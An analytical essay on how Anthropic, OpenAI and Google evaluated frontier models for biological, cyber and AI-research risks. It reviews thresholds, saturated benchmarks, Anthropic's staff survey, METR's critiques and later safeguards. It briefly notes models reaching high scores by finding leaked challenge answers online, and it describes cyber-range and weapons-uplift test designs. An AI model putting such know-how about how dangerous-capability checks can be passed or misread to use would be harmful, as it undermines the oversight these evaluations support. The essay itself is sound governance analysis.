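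### Why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4

Anthropic published far more cutoffs than the other two companies. It ruled out that Sonnet 4 had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold for biological weapons, but said it could not rule this out for Opus 4. These are the main tests it used for that threshold.

| Test | Anthropic's cutoff | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Uplift acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
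| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |

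Anthropic's decisions about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 don't follow from the cutoffs. In the planning trial, Opus 4 stayed within the range that Anthropic calls acceptable, but the company judged its result of 2.53 "sufficiently close" and added protections. Sonnet 4 exceeded the rule-out cutoff on both long virology tasks, and Anthropic cleared it. Anthropic describes scores between 50% and 80% on these tasks as a middle zone that requires additional evaluation. Yet it comments that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but a score below that threshold doesn't show that the model is safe.

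Anthropic also repeatedly observes that Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman points out, this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities, because if Opus 4 might be above the threshold, a somewhat weaker model might be too.

Anthropic's own results support a better argument. The planning trial comes closest to the threat, since groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte who probed the models found substantially increased risk in parts of the process with Opus 4, but no significant increase with Sonnet 4. The distinction between the two models would make sense if Anthropic had said that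 the trial and the specialists' verdict outweighed the virology tasks, and why, but it mostly doesn't say which tests decided the matter.

Even this argument would have weak points. Anthropic used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 in the trial and thought it likely less capable than the finished model. The groups were also too small to give a precise ratio. Anthropic gives the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 15%, Sonnet 4's 42% would be an uplift of 2.8 times, at the limit of what Anthropic considers acceptable.

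Anthropic's threshold could reasonably fall between Opus 4, which it treated as dangerous, and Sonnet 4, which it treated as safe, because Opus 4 did much better in the trial and on the first virology task. Noosphere89, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, went too far in thinking that Anthropic should have treated both models as dangerous or neither. But it's reasonable to doubt that Anthropic showed Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold.

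### Two cutoffs that Stein-Perlman calls absurd

Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds for the planning trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions "absurd". His footnote gives no reasons and refers readers to his website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, but Anthropic's figures provide good grounds for the criticism.

The upper cutoff in the planning trial was an uplift of five times. Since the control group averaged 25%, participants with a model would have had to average 125%. Anthropic offers an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, participants would have needed 105%. Both cutoffs might have looked sensible before the trial. If the control group had averaged 10%, an uplift of five times would have meant only 50%. A ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model, and Anthropic kept the cutoff in its report after the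 control group's score had made it impossible to meet. This did little harm in practice, because the company didn't wait for a fivefold uplift before protecting Opus 4.

The cutoff for the knowledge questions was attainable but very high. The test was meant to detect danger from people with an undergraduate degree, and the model stood in for a novice with AI help. Anthropic would have been concerned only if the model matched or beat PhD-level specialists on more than 80% of the questions. Leaving ties aside, you would expect one specialist to beat another equally good one on about half. Both Claude models beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions, or 52%, so they were roughly as good as specialists. Anthropic describes this result as "well below the threshold of concern", though it also warns that the scores are unreliable because people graded the answers.

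### LAB-Bench in two consecutive reports

In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as quoted by Stein-Perlman, Anthropic called its LAB-Bench evaluation saturated and said it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". A few months later, in its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic listed four parts of LAB-Bench among its ASL-3 tests and gave them a threshold, which neither model reached. It did not repeat the earlier warning or explain why the test had become useful again.

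The test can't have become harder for the new models, because Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three of its four parts. Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on those three, which cover laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. It missed the threshold only because Anthropic requires human level on all four parts, and it was much worse than people at interpreting figures. A model could therefore far outperform specialists on protocols and cloning and still be judged safe because it reads figures poorly. That judgment would be valid only if an attacker had to interpret figures and had no way around the model's weakness, such as describing the figures to it in words. Anthropic argues neither point, and it ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools.

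Anthropic says the benchmark lets it track progress between models, which may be an innocent reason for keeping it. The inconsistency can't have affected the outcome for Opus 4, which got the stronger protections anyway. It matters for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic was claiming to have ruled out a dangerous level of capability and LAB-Bench was one of the few tests the model hadn't passed.

### Hacking scores with no stated danger level

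OpenAI concluded, in part, that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag cyber challenges. Stein-Perlman objects that Deep Research had already solved 70% of them and that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger.

He describes the 70% as a result without internet access, but OpenAI's report gives 70% for the released version with browsing and 47% without. He may have meant a research version that lacked the final safety training and whose settings OpenAI had adjusted to improve its results without browsing. Browsing matters because the challenges were public and some of their solutions were online. On single attempts, the success rate with browsing fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, about the same as without browsing, when OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or answers. The 47% is therefore a better guide to what the model could do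 against a system that nobody had written about.

OpenAI evidently had a danger level but didn't publish it. It compares each result with "indicator" thresholds, and it said that Deep Research had passed the one for medium risk but not the one for high risk, even on OpenAI's most generous estimate. If OpenAI based the high-risk threshold on the professional challenges alone, a reader can infer that it was above 70% of them, but not whether it was 75% or 95%. Two months later, o3 solved 59% without browsing, up from 47%, and OpenAI again judged this insufficient without giving the threshold.

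OpenAI also explained why a high score in cybersecurity might not be alarming, which it didn't do for biology. A capture-the-flag challenge contains a known weakness, comes with a hint about how to start and carries little risk of being caught. A real intruder has to find the weakness, link several together and avoid the defenders. The company concluded that success on these challenges doesn't show that a model can run a complex operation, and said it would build a more realistic test.

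OpenAI tested whether o3 could get from one compromised computer to sensitive data in cloud storage, in a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer. The model never succeeded unaided or with a rough plan as a hint, but it succeeded fairly reliably when OpenAI supplied part of the solution in code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. These results support OpenAI's conclusion much better than the phrase "sufficiently succeed" does, because they show something the model could not do.

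Anthropic names the tests that matter most, its network challenges and a set of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, but leaves out the most important result. Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. On the three simulated networks, Anthropic reports only "generally higher performance than Claude Sonnet 3.7". According to Stein-Perlman, the older model had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well. Anthropic had called these the most realistic tests of autonomous attacks and written that success on them, together with strong low-level skills, could indicate significant help for novices. It gives neither a score nor a cutoff for them, yet concludes that its models lack catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

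Anthropic may have had good reason to discount the results, because the model used attack software that experts had designed for the purpose, and some of the success was due to the software. But Anthropic doesn't say how much it discounted them.

Google does best of the three on this point. Its published cyber scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, and Stein-Perlman accepts this. But Google, too, gave no figure for its alert threshold, which the model had reached, or for the critical level, so readers can't judge how far below the critical level the model was.

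### Saying in advance what would change the conclusion

Most of these gaps would be smaller if the companies had published, before testing, which results would falsify their conclusions. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions in the three reports they scored. Anthropic's cutoffs come close, but each applies to a single test, and the company gives no rule for a model that scores below some cutoffs and above others.

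The timing of a developer's judgement about a test matters because nearly every test has flaws, and a developer that has just seen an unwelcome score has a strong incentive to look for them. Anthropic declared one test saturated after Claude models beat the expert virologists, which was the threshold it had set for that test. OpenAI said much the same about its long-form questions after o3 did well on them. Both companies treated high scores as a problem with the test, though they would have counted low scores as evidence of safety. These judgements may be correct, but when a company makes them after seeing the results, outsiders can't tell whether they are sound or just convenient.

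Anthropic's computational biology tasks, which concern a higher threshold called ASL-4, are a harder case. Outside partners helped set lower and upper bounds for six tasks. All the models scored clearly below the lower bound on four tasks, but half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded it on another. Anthropic explained that models could get very high scores on some tasks by finding answers in the scientific literature, although the tasks were meant to test work on novel pathogens. It concluded that both models were still far from dangerous in this respect. OpenAI's hacking results show that leaked answers are a real problem, but OpenAI removed the affected attempts and published the new scores, so readers could see how much difference the leaks made. Anthropic gives no corrected scores for its biology tasks.

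Anthropic was more careful with a set of questions on creative biology. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41% and Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic said it didn't know what a passing score would be. It treated the small increase as weak evidence that Opus 4 was no more dangerous than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but declined to use it to firmly rule out dangerous capabilities, because models that improve gradually can cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

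Before testing Sonnet 4, Anthropic could have written a one-sentence falsification condition, saying it would drop the rule-out if uplift in the trial exceeded 2.8 times or if the model scored above 50% on either virology task. Sonnet 4 would have met that condition, and the company would have had to add protections, run further tests or explain publicly why it was changing its mind. Stein-Perlman thinks it "should be easy" for companies to say how they interpret results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

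OpenAI had already done something similar for another risk. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, describes how the company tested whether GPT-4o could change people's opinions, using thresholds it had registered in advance. Voice conversations came out as low risk and text only "marginally" crossed into medium, but OpenAI still rated the model medium overall. However, persuasion is easier to measure than help with a weapon, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after the test.

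### What can be said for high thresholds and overall judgement

In the same comment, Noosphere89 defends Anthropic's very high cutoffs. He argues that tests of this period didn't require a model to keep track of a lot of material or to learn continuously as it worked, and that those two abilities account for much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. If so, a model might need an extraordinary score before it could help an attacker much. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this view some support, since novices with models that did very well on written tests rarely completed the laboratory work.

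This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't establish how high. Even if an uplift of two times might be too low, that doesn't justify choosing five. The argument also works only if the developer states it, as OpenAI did for capture-the-flag challenges. Readers could then examine the reasoning and ask for a better test. Ho and Berg shared the doubts about the tests but reached nearly the opposite practical conclusion, that developers needed harder evaluations, and precautions in the meantime.

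The other defence is that no formula can combine a dozen imperfect tests. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to what it calls holistic judgement, based on all the available evidence and on how robust the methods were. This is reasonable, because even tests of similar skills can disagree, and a company that relied on only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion. In the comments on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the creator of BioLP-bench says that two models can score about the same on ProtocolQA while one gets twice as many answers right as the other on his test. He concludes that researchers may not be measuring what they think they are. Another commenter is less worried, because human experts and the model o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so the BioLP-bench questions might just be harder.

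But a developer can make a holistic judgement and still say which results would change it, as a doctor usually can with a diagnosis. Anthropic's middle zone is a workable model, because a score there triggers more testing and doesn't settle the matter automatically. Samadi accepts that public reports have to compress a long internal process, and asks only that readers be able to follow the main steps from task to result to threshold. Secrecy may sometimes prevent even that, since Anthropic withholds some biological thresholds and results it considers too sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners.

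### Whether the 2026 reports do better

Stein-Perlman later observed that, by August 2025, the leading companies had stopped denying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and had begun to rely on safeguards. For those models, a falsification condition in biology now has to concern either the next threshold up or the safeguards.

OpenAI ruled out High for longer in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the capture-the-flag score of OpenAI's models rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and that the company warned that some upcoming models might reach High. The 27% is very unlikely to be on the same scale as o3's 59%, because that would mean GPT-5 was much worse at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone holding OpenAI to a fixed score set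 in April would therefore have needed a new one by August.

Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether OpenAI's and Google's 2026 reports state what would change their conclusions, and outside criticism gives little sign that they do. OpenAI's framework, as Samadi described it in March 2026, still left the decision to overall judgement. Thezvi complained about unexplained scores in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that Google had not said which scores would be concerning.

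Fewer tests can now produce a reassuring result. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's question sets. It also performed strongly on longer tasks that required it to act on its own, but those results were less conclusive. A developer could no longer rule out a biological capability in such a model by comparing its scores on those question sets with the experts' scores.

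## Staff surveys and expert judgement where the tests are saturated

By February 2026 Anthropic was running out of automated tests that its best model could fail. The company wanted to rule out the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one of its entry-level researchers, but two sets of research tasks it had built for this purpose no longer helped much. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of the first set. On the second, which used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the set's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

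Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", and listed five pieces of evidence about the model's abilities.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 difficult software repairs | Solved 21.24 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or close to saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6 |
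| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady for about a year, with "low confidence" |

The model solved 47% of the software repairs, so that test was not yet saturated. The score was just under the 50% cutoff that Anthropic had used for a similar test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a narrow miss on well-defined repairs is weak evidence of whether a model can do research. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

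In November 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. In a post reproduced by the forum user wunan, he wrote that Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research, though he suspected that the staff's reports of large productivity gains were inflated. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model under its existing protections but that its process for deciding was "breaking down". He responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in place of the failed rule-out tests.

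A developer whose tests are saturated can write harder ones, but these take time to build and may saturate quickly too. It can also measure what happens inside the company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor describes a proposal that includes 14 measures for this, among them controlled experiments, staff surveys and records of how research is done. Surveys are the easiest of these to run, and staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but their impressions are hard to turn into a probability.

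### Why sixteen answers below 50% don't make a risk very low

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out that a person who chose it might have put the chance anywhere from 0% to 50%.

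If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, each would still have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. Their agreement doesn't make the chance much smaller either. They were all judging the same model from much the same experience, so their estimates can't be multiplied together like the probabilities of independent events.

The effect on the final estimate is easier to see if the risk is split into two factors:

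risk = (chance that the model can replace a researcher) × (chance of catastrophe if it can)

With no information, the first factor could be as high as 1. An answer of "below 50%" lowers that limit to one half. The survey therefore halves the highest possible risk, and the rest of the reduction to "very low" has to come from somewhere else. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

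The small number of respondents is a separate weakness. If Anthropic had chosen 15 of its technical staff at random and all of them had answered "below 50%", up to about 18% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. The actual sample was not random. Anthropic sensibly included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles so that enthusiasts wouldn't dominate. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model but not the finished one. METR classes the sample size as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one. This seems right, since a thousand answers of "below 50%" would have been just as ambiguous.

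Anthropic's best defence is that its survey used a low threshold. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would still be far from able to replace the whole research staff, so a 40% chance that a model can do the first might be compatible with a very small chance that it can do the second. But Anthropic would have to estimate the gap between the two, and it says only that the gap is large.

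The written comments are better evidence than the count because they describe specific failures that staff had seen, all of which would get in the way of running a research project. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week-long task with unclear goals, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and failed to revise its plans when it learned something new. But the question was about what the model could do after three months of better tools, so each weakness counts only if such tools wouldn't fix it.

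### The five people Anthropic contacted again

Anthropic disclosed in its report on Opus 4.6 that five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option at first. It said that it went back to all five, and that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold while others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

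METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

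The follow-up could also bias the result even if everyone was honest. People who misread a question can err in either direction. Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could find and correct mistakes that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have avoided this.

METR was more concerned that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It rated this a minor issue.

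The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level of protection then under consideration, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which an unsure employee could easily take as the expected answer.

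METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the public report. One was to say that a respondent had never directly answered. The other was to describe the improvements staff had to imagine as "modest", as the survey had. Without that word, readers would think staff had ruled out more than they had. Neither correction changes the survey answers. In its updated review, METR dropped both objections and no longer found fault with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it kept its objections to the reasoning.

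### How well people judge what AI does for them

METR had another reason to doubt the survey. In a randomised trial in 2025, it let experienced software developers use AI tools on some tasks but not others. The developers believed the tools made them faster, but METR (2025) found that they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 in one kind of work, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them, let alone by how much.

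That trial found that people overestimated the model, whereas a safety reviewer would worry about underestimates. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the true risk would be lower than their answers implied. But METR was most sceptical that people could judge how much a model would improve with better tools when they had spent little time with it. People who have only seen a model used badly may underestimate it.

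Answers also seem to depend on what people have heard. In a later survey about AI use, respondents estimated on average that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had the earlier trial in mind (METR, 2026).

### Research can speed up before AI takes it over

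METR's second main objection would hold even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replies that AI could greatly speed up AI development well before that point, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still decided what to study.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes into work AI can do, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that part. The whole project then goes faster by

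1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If execution takes 80% of the time and AI does it ten times faster, the project finishes about 3.6 times sooner. Even instant execution would make it at most five times faster, because people would still need the other 20% of the time. Real projects also have to wait for training runs, which faster coding doesn't shorten. Still, a developer could pass every test for full automation and be moving several times faster than before.

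Anthropic had recognised this danger elsewhere in the same document. In its recommendations for the industry, it describes the capability of concern as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its argument about Opus 4.6 deals almost entirely with full automation. Its evidence on acceleration was its tracking of progress between models, in which it had low confidence, and the survey's estimates of productivity gains. These ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive with the model. Doubling individual output need not double the company's progress, but Anthropic didn't explain how much it thought progress had changed as a result.

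METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for every other field. Anthropic assumed that a model would be able to automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably correct, but it is an empirical claim, and Anthropic could have supported it by comparing models with experts in several fields.

### METR agreed with the conclusion

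Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its review rates Anthropic's main claims separately. METR agreed that the model couldn't fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to consider the risk low. It based its agreement with the final conclusion on other evidence.

That evidence came mainly from outside the report. METR had tested the model on long software tasks, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared some examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it, and its scores on a general index of ability. METR found these helpful but not sufficient. It says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had been limited to the published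 evidence.

Months of uneventful public use are fairly good evidence about a model's ability, since thousands of capable people had every reason to automate their work with it. They are weaker evidence about secret projects, whose owners would not announce a success. But Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it wrote its February report, because it released the model that same month. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has tried it, so it can't rely on such evidence for its next model either.

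METR gave none of its objections the most serious of its three grades, which it reserves for issues likely to change the conclusion. It says that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have raised some of the objections to that grade.

### Staff estimates against measured progress

METR returned to the question of acceleration from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

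The main public evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered them quickly and because one employee's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

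The numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because in the formula above, a researcher who becomes 12 times faster at half of the job completes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. But a reader who saw only the poll would badly overestimate the acceleration.

Expert judgement from outside the company was also a poor guide, though it erred in the opposite direction. Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

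Much of the investigation relied on the kinds of evidence METR had recommended in its May review, which asked Anthropic to track its algorithmic efficiency and research spending. By the autumn, METR could examine data on both, including spending on AI agents over time. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Readers can still see how changing those assumptions would change the answer, which they can't do with a box marked "below 50%".

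The findings support METR's second objection. Staff told the investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous work had played only a small role so far. Progress had roughly doubled while people still ran the research, so a test for full automation could have missed the change. The findings don't show that the February conclusion about Opus 4.6 was wrong, because the November estimate draws on much stronger models that Anthropic hadn't released, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

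Anthropic had moved away from relying on staff opinion by then. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* says Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design among its outside testers. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its report on that model. The next estimate, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included new internal models.

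Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The current policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The estimate of 1.9 is very close to that, and its interval includes values above and below two. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.7 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against its policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

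### A handful of experts on novel weapons

Anthropic's conclusions about biology depend just as much on human judgement. To decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, Anthropic had specialists and non-specialists work with the model and then assessed what it produced. They found that it fell short in strategic judgement, in the quality of its ideas and in knowing how far to trust its own technical advice. This is better evidence than the staff survey, which mostly asked people to guess about the future, because an expert who finds a fatal mistake in a plan has observed something about the model.

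MCNAIR raised concerns about how few experts there were. It estimated that there might have been fewer than ten in all, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons and how feasible its proposals were.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that appears only in some areas of chemistry, and each expert has an even chance of finding it. Three experts would all miss it one time in eight, and nine would all miss it about one time in 500. This assumes that the experts work independently and know different areas. If they all trained in the same speciality or tried the same few problems, adding more experts would help much less. A report should therefore describe the range of the experts' knowledge and how far they disagreed, as well as their number.

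Even so, MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. The threshold is high, and a few experts can be enough to find that a model makes basic strategic errors. Relying on a few experts becomes a bigger problem as models approach the threshold, because the errors are subtler and experts are more likely to disagree about them.

Earlier, in February, Anthropic called the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", "with substantial uncertainty", but called the risk from automated research "very low" without any such qualification. Both conclusions depended heavily on judgement, so the more cautious wording for weapons suited the evidence better.

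Exercises with experts are also slow. In the February report, the result listed for Opus 4.6 in the weapons-planning trial came from a much older model, Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had not repeated the trial. This did no harm in this case, since Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections against known weapons. But a company can't use a weaker model's score to rule out an ability in a new model. MCNAIR expects such delays to become more serious as models improve faster and as companies use powerful models internally before anyone has had time to test them.

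MCNAIR therefore recommends more experts and new automated tests. It found that Anthropic had added no automated CB-2 test since the RNA design task in May 2026. New tests would help only if they covered what the experts currently judge, such as whether a model can choose a promising approach and abandon a bad one, and there is no agreed way to grade that automatically. Anthropic has made more progress on the number of experts, with 32 participants in its November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2.

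The group also wants an outside body to check the experts' findings against the unpublished evidence. It cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a model, because SecureBio describes a review in which the assessor sees all the data behind a conclusion and can ask follow-up questions.

### When OpenAI's tests and METR's own tests fall short

METR had the same difficulty in June 2026, when it tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated certain attempts. When it discarded them, it lost the data for several of the longest tasks and got an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. According to R&D World, METR didn't consider any of its figures a robust measurement.

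METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The measurements could not establish this, so METR relied on its own use of a version of the model without the usual restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR disclosed that the measurement had failed, so readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. But the conclusion is still the judgement of a small group of people, and the objections to Anthropic's experts apply to some extent to METR's.

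Critics who work only from published reports also have to rely on judgement. Thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's tests of that model "pretty thin" and was not confident that they would detect a new dangerous capability. He still thought the model unlikely to pose large new risks, based on his overall impression and other people's reactions to it. He considered this evidence conclusive because he thought GPT-5.5 was far enough from the danger level. This kind of judgement works only when a model is far from that level, so it is least useful for models close to it, where decisions need the most care.

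Google's use of judgement has had less outside scrutiny of this kind. METR lists evaluations of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers, but none of a Gemini model.

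## Whether the results called for safeguards

The leading companies began to rely on safeguards against biological misuse over a few months in 2025. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May, though not to Claude Sonnet 4. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, and as a precaution treated it as having High biological capability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted in late August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons.

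In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June, OpenAI had argued for acting before it had proof. In a passage that Futurism quotes, the company said it wasn't "acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding how much protection was enough. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety work, expected some successors of o3 to be able to help amateurs. He worried about people reproducing threats that experts already understood, not about models inventing new ones.

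### What a precautionary designation asserts

A company that designates a model as a precaution isn't claiming that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a known pathogen. It was equally open about cybersecurity in the card for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model it released in February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in that field, but the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

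To justify a precaution, a company only has to claim that the chance of the model being above the threshold is too large to ignore. The designation would be the same whether the company privately put that chance at 5% or 60%.

For this model, the precaution answers Stein-Perlman's original complaint that strong results didn't support a conclusion of safety, because the company no longer draws that conclusion. But it still hasn't explained what its scores mean or which score would be dangerous. Hardly any test result could show that a precaution was wrong, either, because a company can be right to take one even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

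The missing explanation still matters for models just below the High threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI stated without qualification in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity. Three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. The two designations don't show whether the newer model was much better at hacking or OpenAI had begun to demand stronger evidence before ruling out High.

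In August 2025 Stein-Perlman found that the companies had uneven evidence for their safeguards, both those against misuse through their own services and those against theft of model weights.

| Company | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence that it was robust | Adequate if its claims were true, but it excluded many insiders |
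| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence that it was robust | No statement of which attackers it could stop |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Credible claim to meet a standard that he thought too low |

Stein-Perlman measured protection against theft on a five-level scale from RAND. He thought the models of 2025 needed level 3, because criminals might steal a model and publish it. Google claimed level 2, the level its own framework recommends. He also warned that some companies' protections against misuse seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on, and events at Anthropic later proved him right.

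### Models that might already have been dangerous

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was concerned about models that companies had released without these protections. In mid-2025 he thought it plausible that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had already passed the biological thresholds in their developers' frameworks. He put the chance at perhaps 35% for a well-elicited o3. All three models beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and he knew of no public test that ruled out the danger. Anthropic's weapons-planning trial came closest to doing so, but the company had published few details about it and had not run it on o3 or Gemini.

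If the chance that a model is above the threshold is 35%, it is still more likely to be below, so a company that considered only which was more likely would release it without extra safeguards. Greenblatt argued that a company in this position should instead state how uncertain it was, preferably as a number, and either hire independent experts to audit its decision and publish their own view or publish far more about the tests it relied on. If it had no safeguards ready but thought the release was worth the risk, Greenblatt wanted it to say how many deaths it expected and why the benefits were greater.

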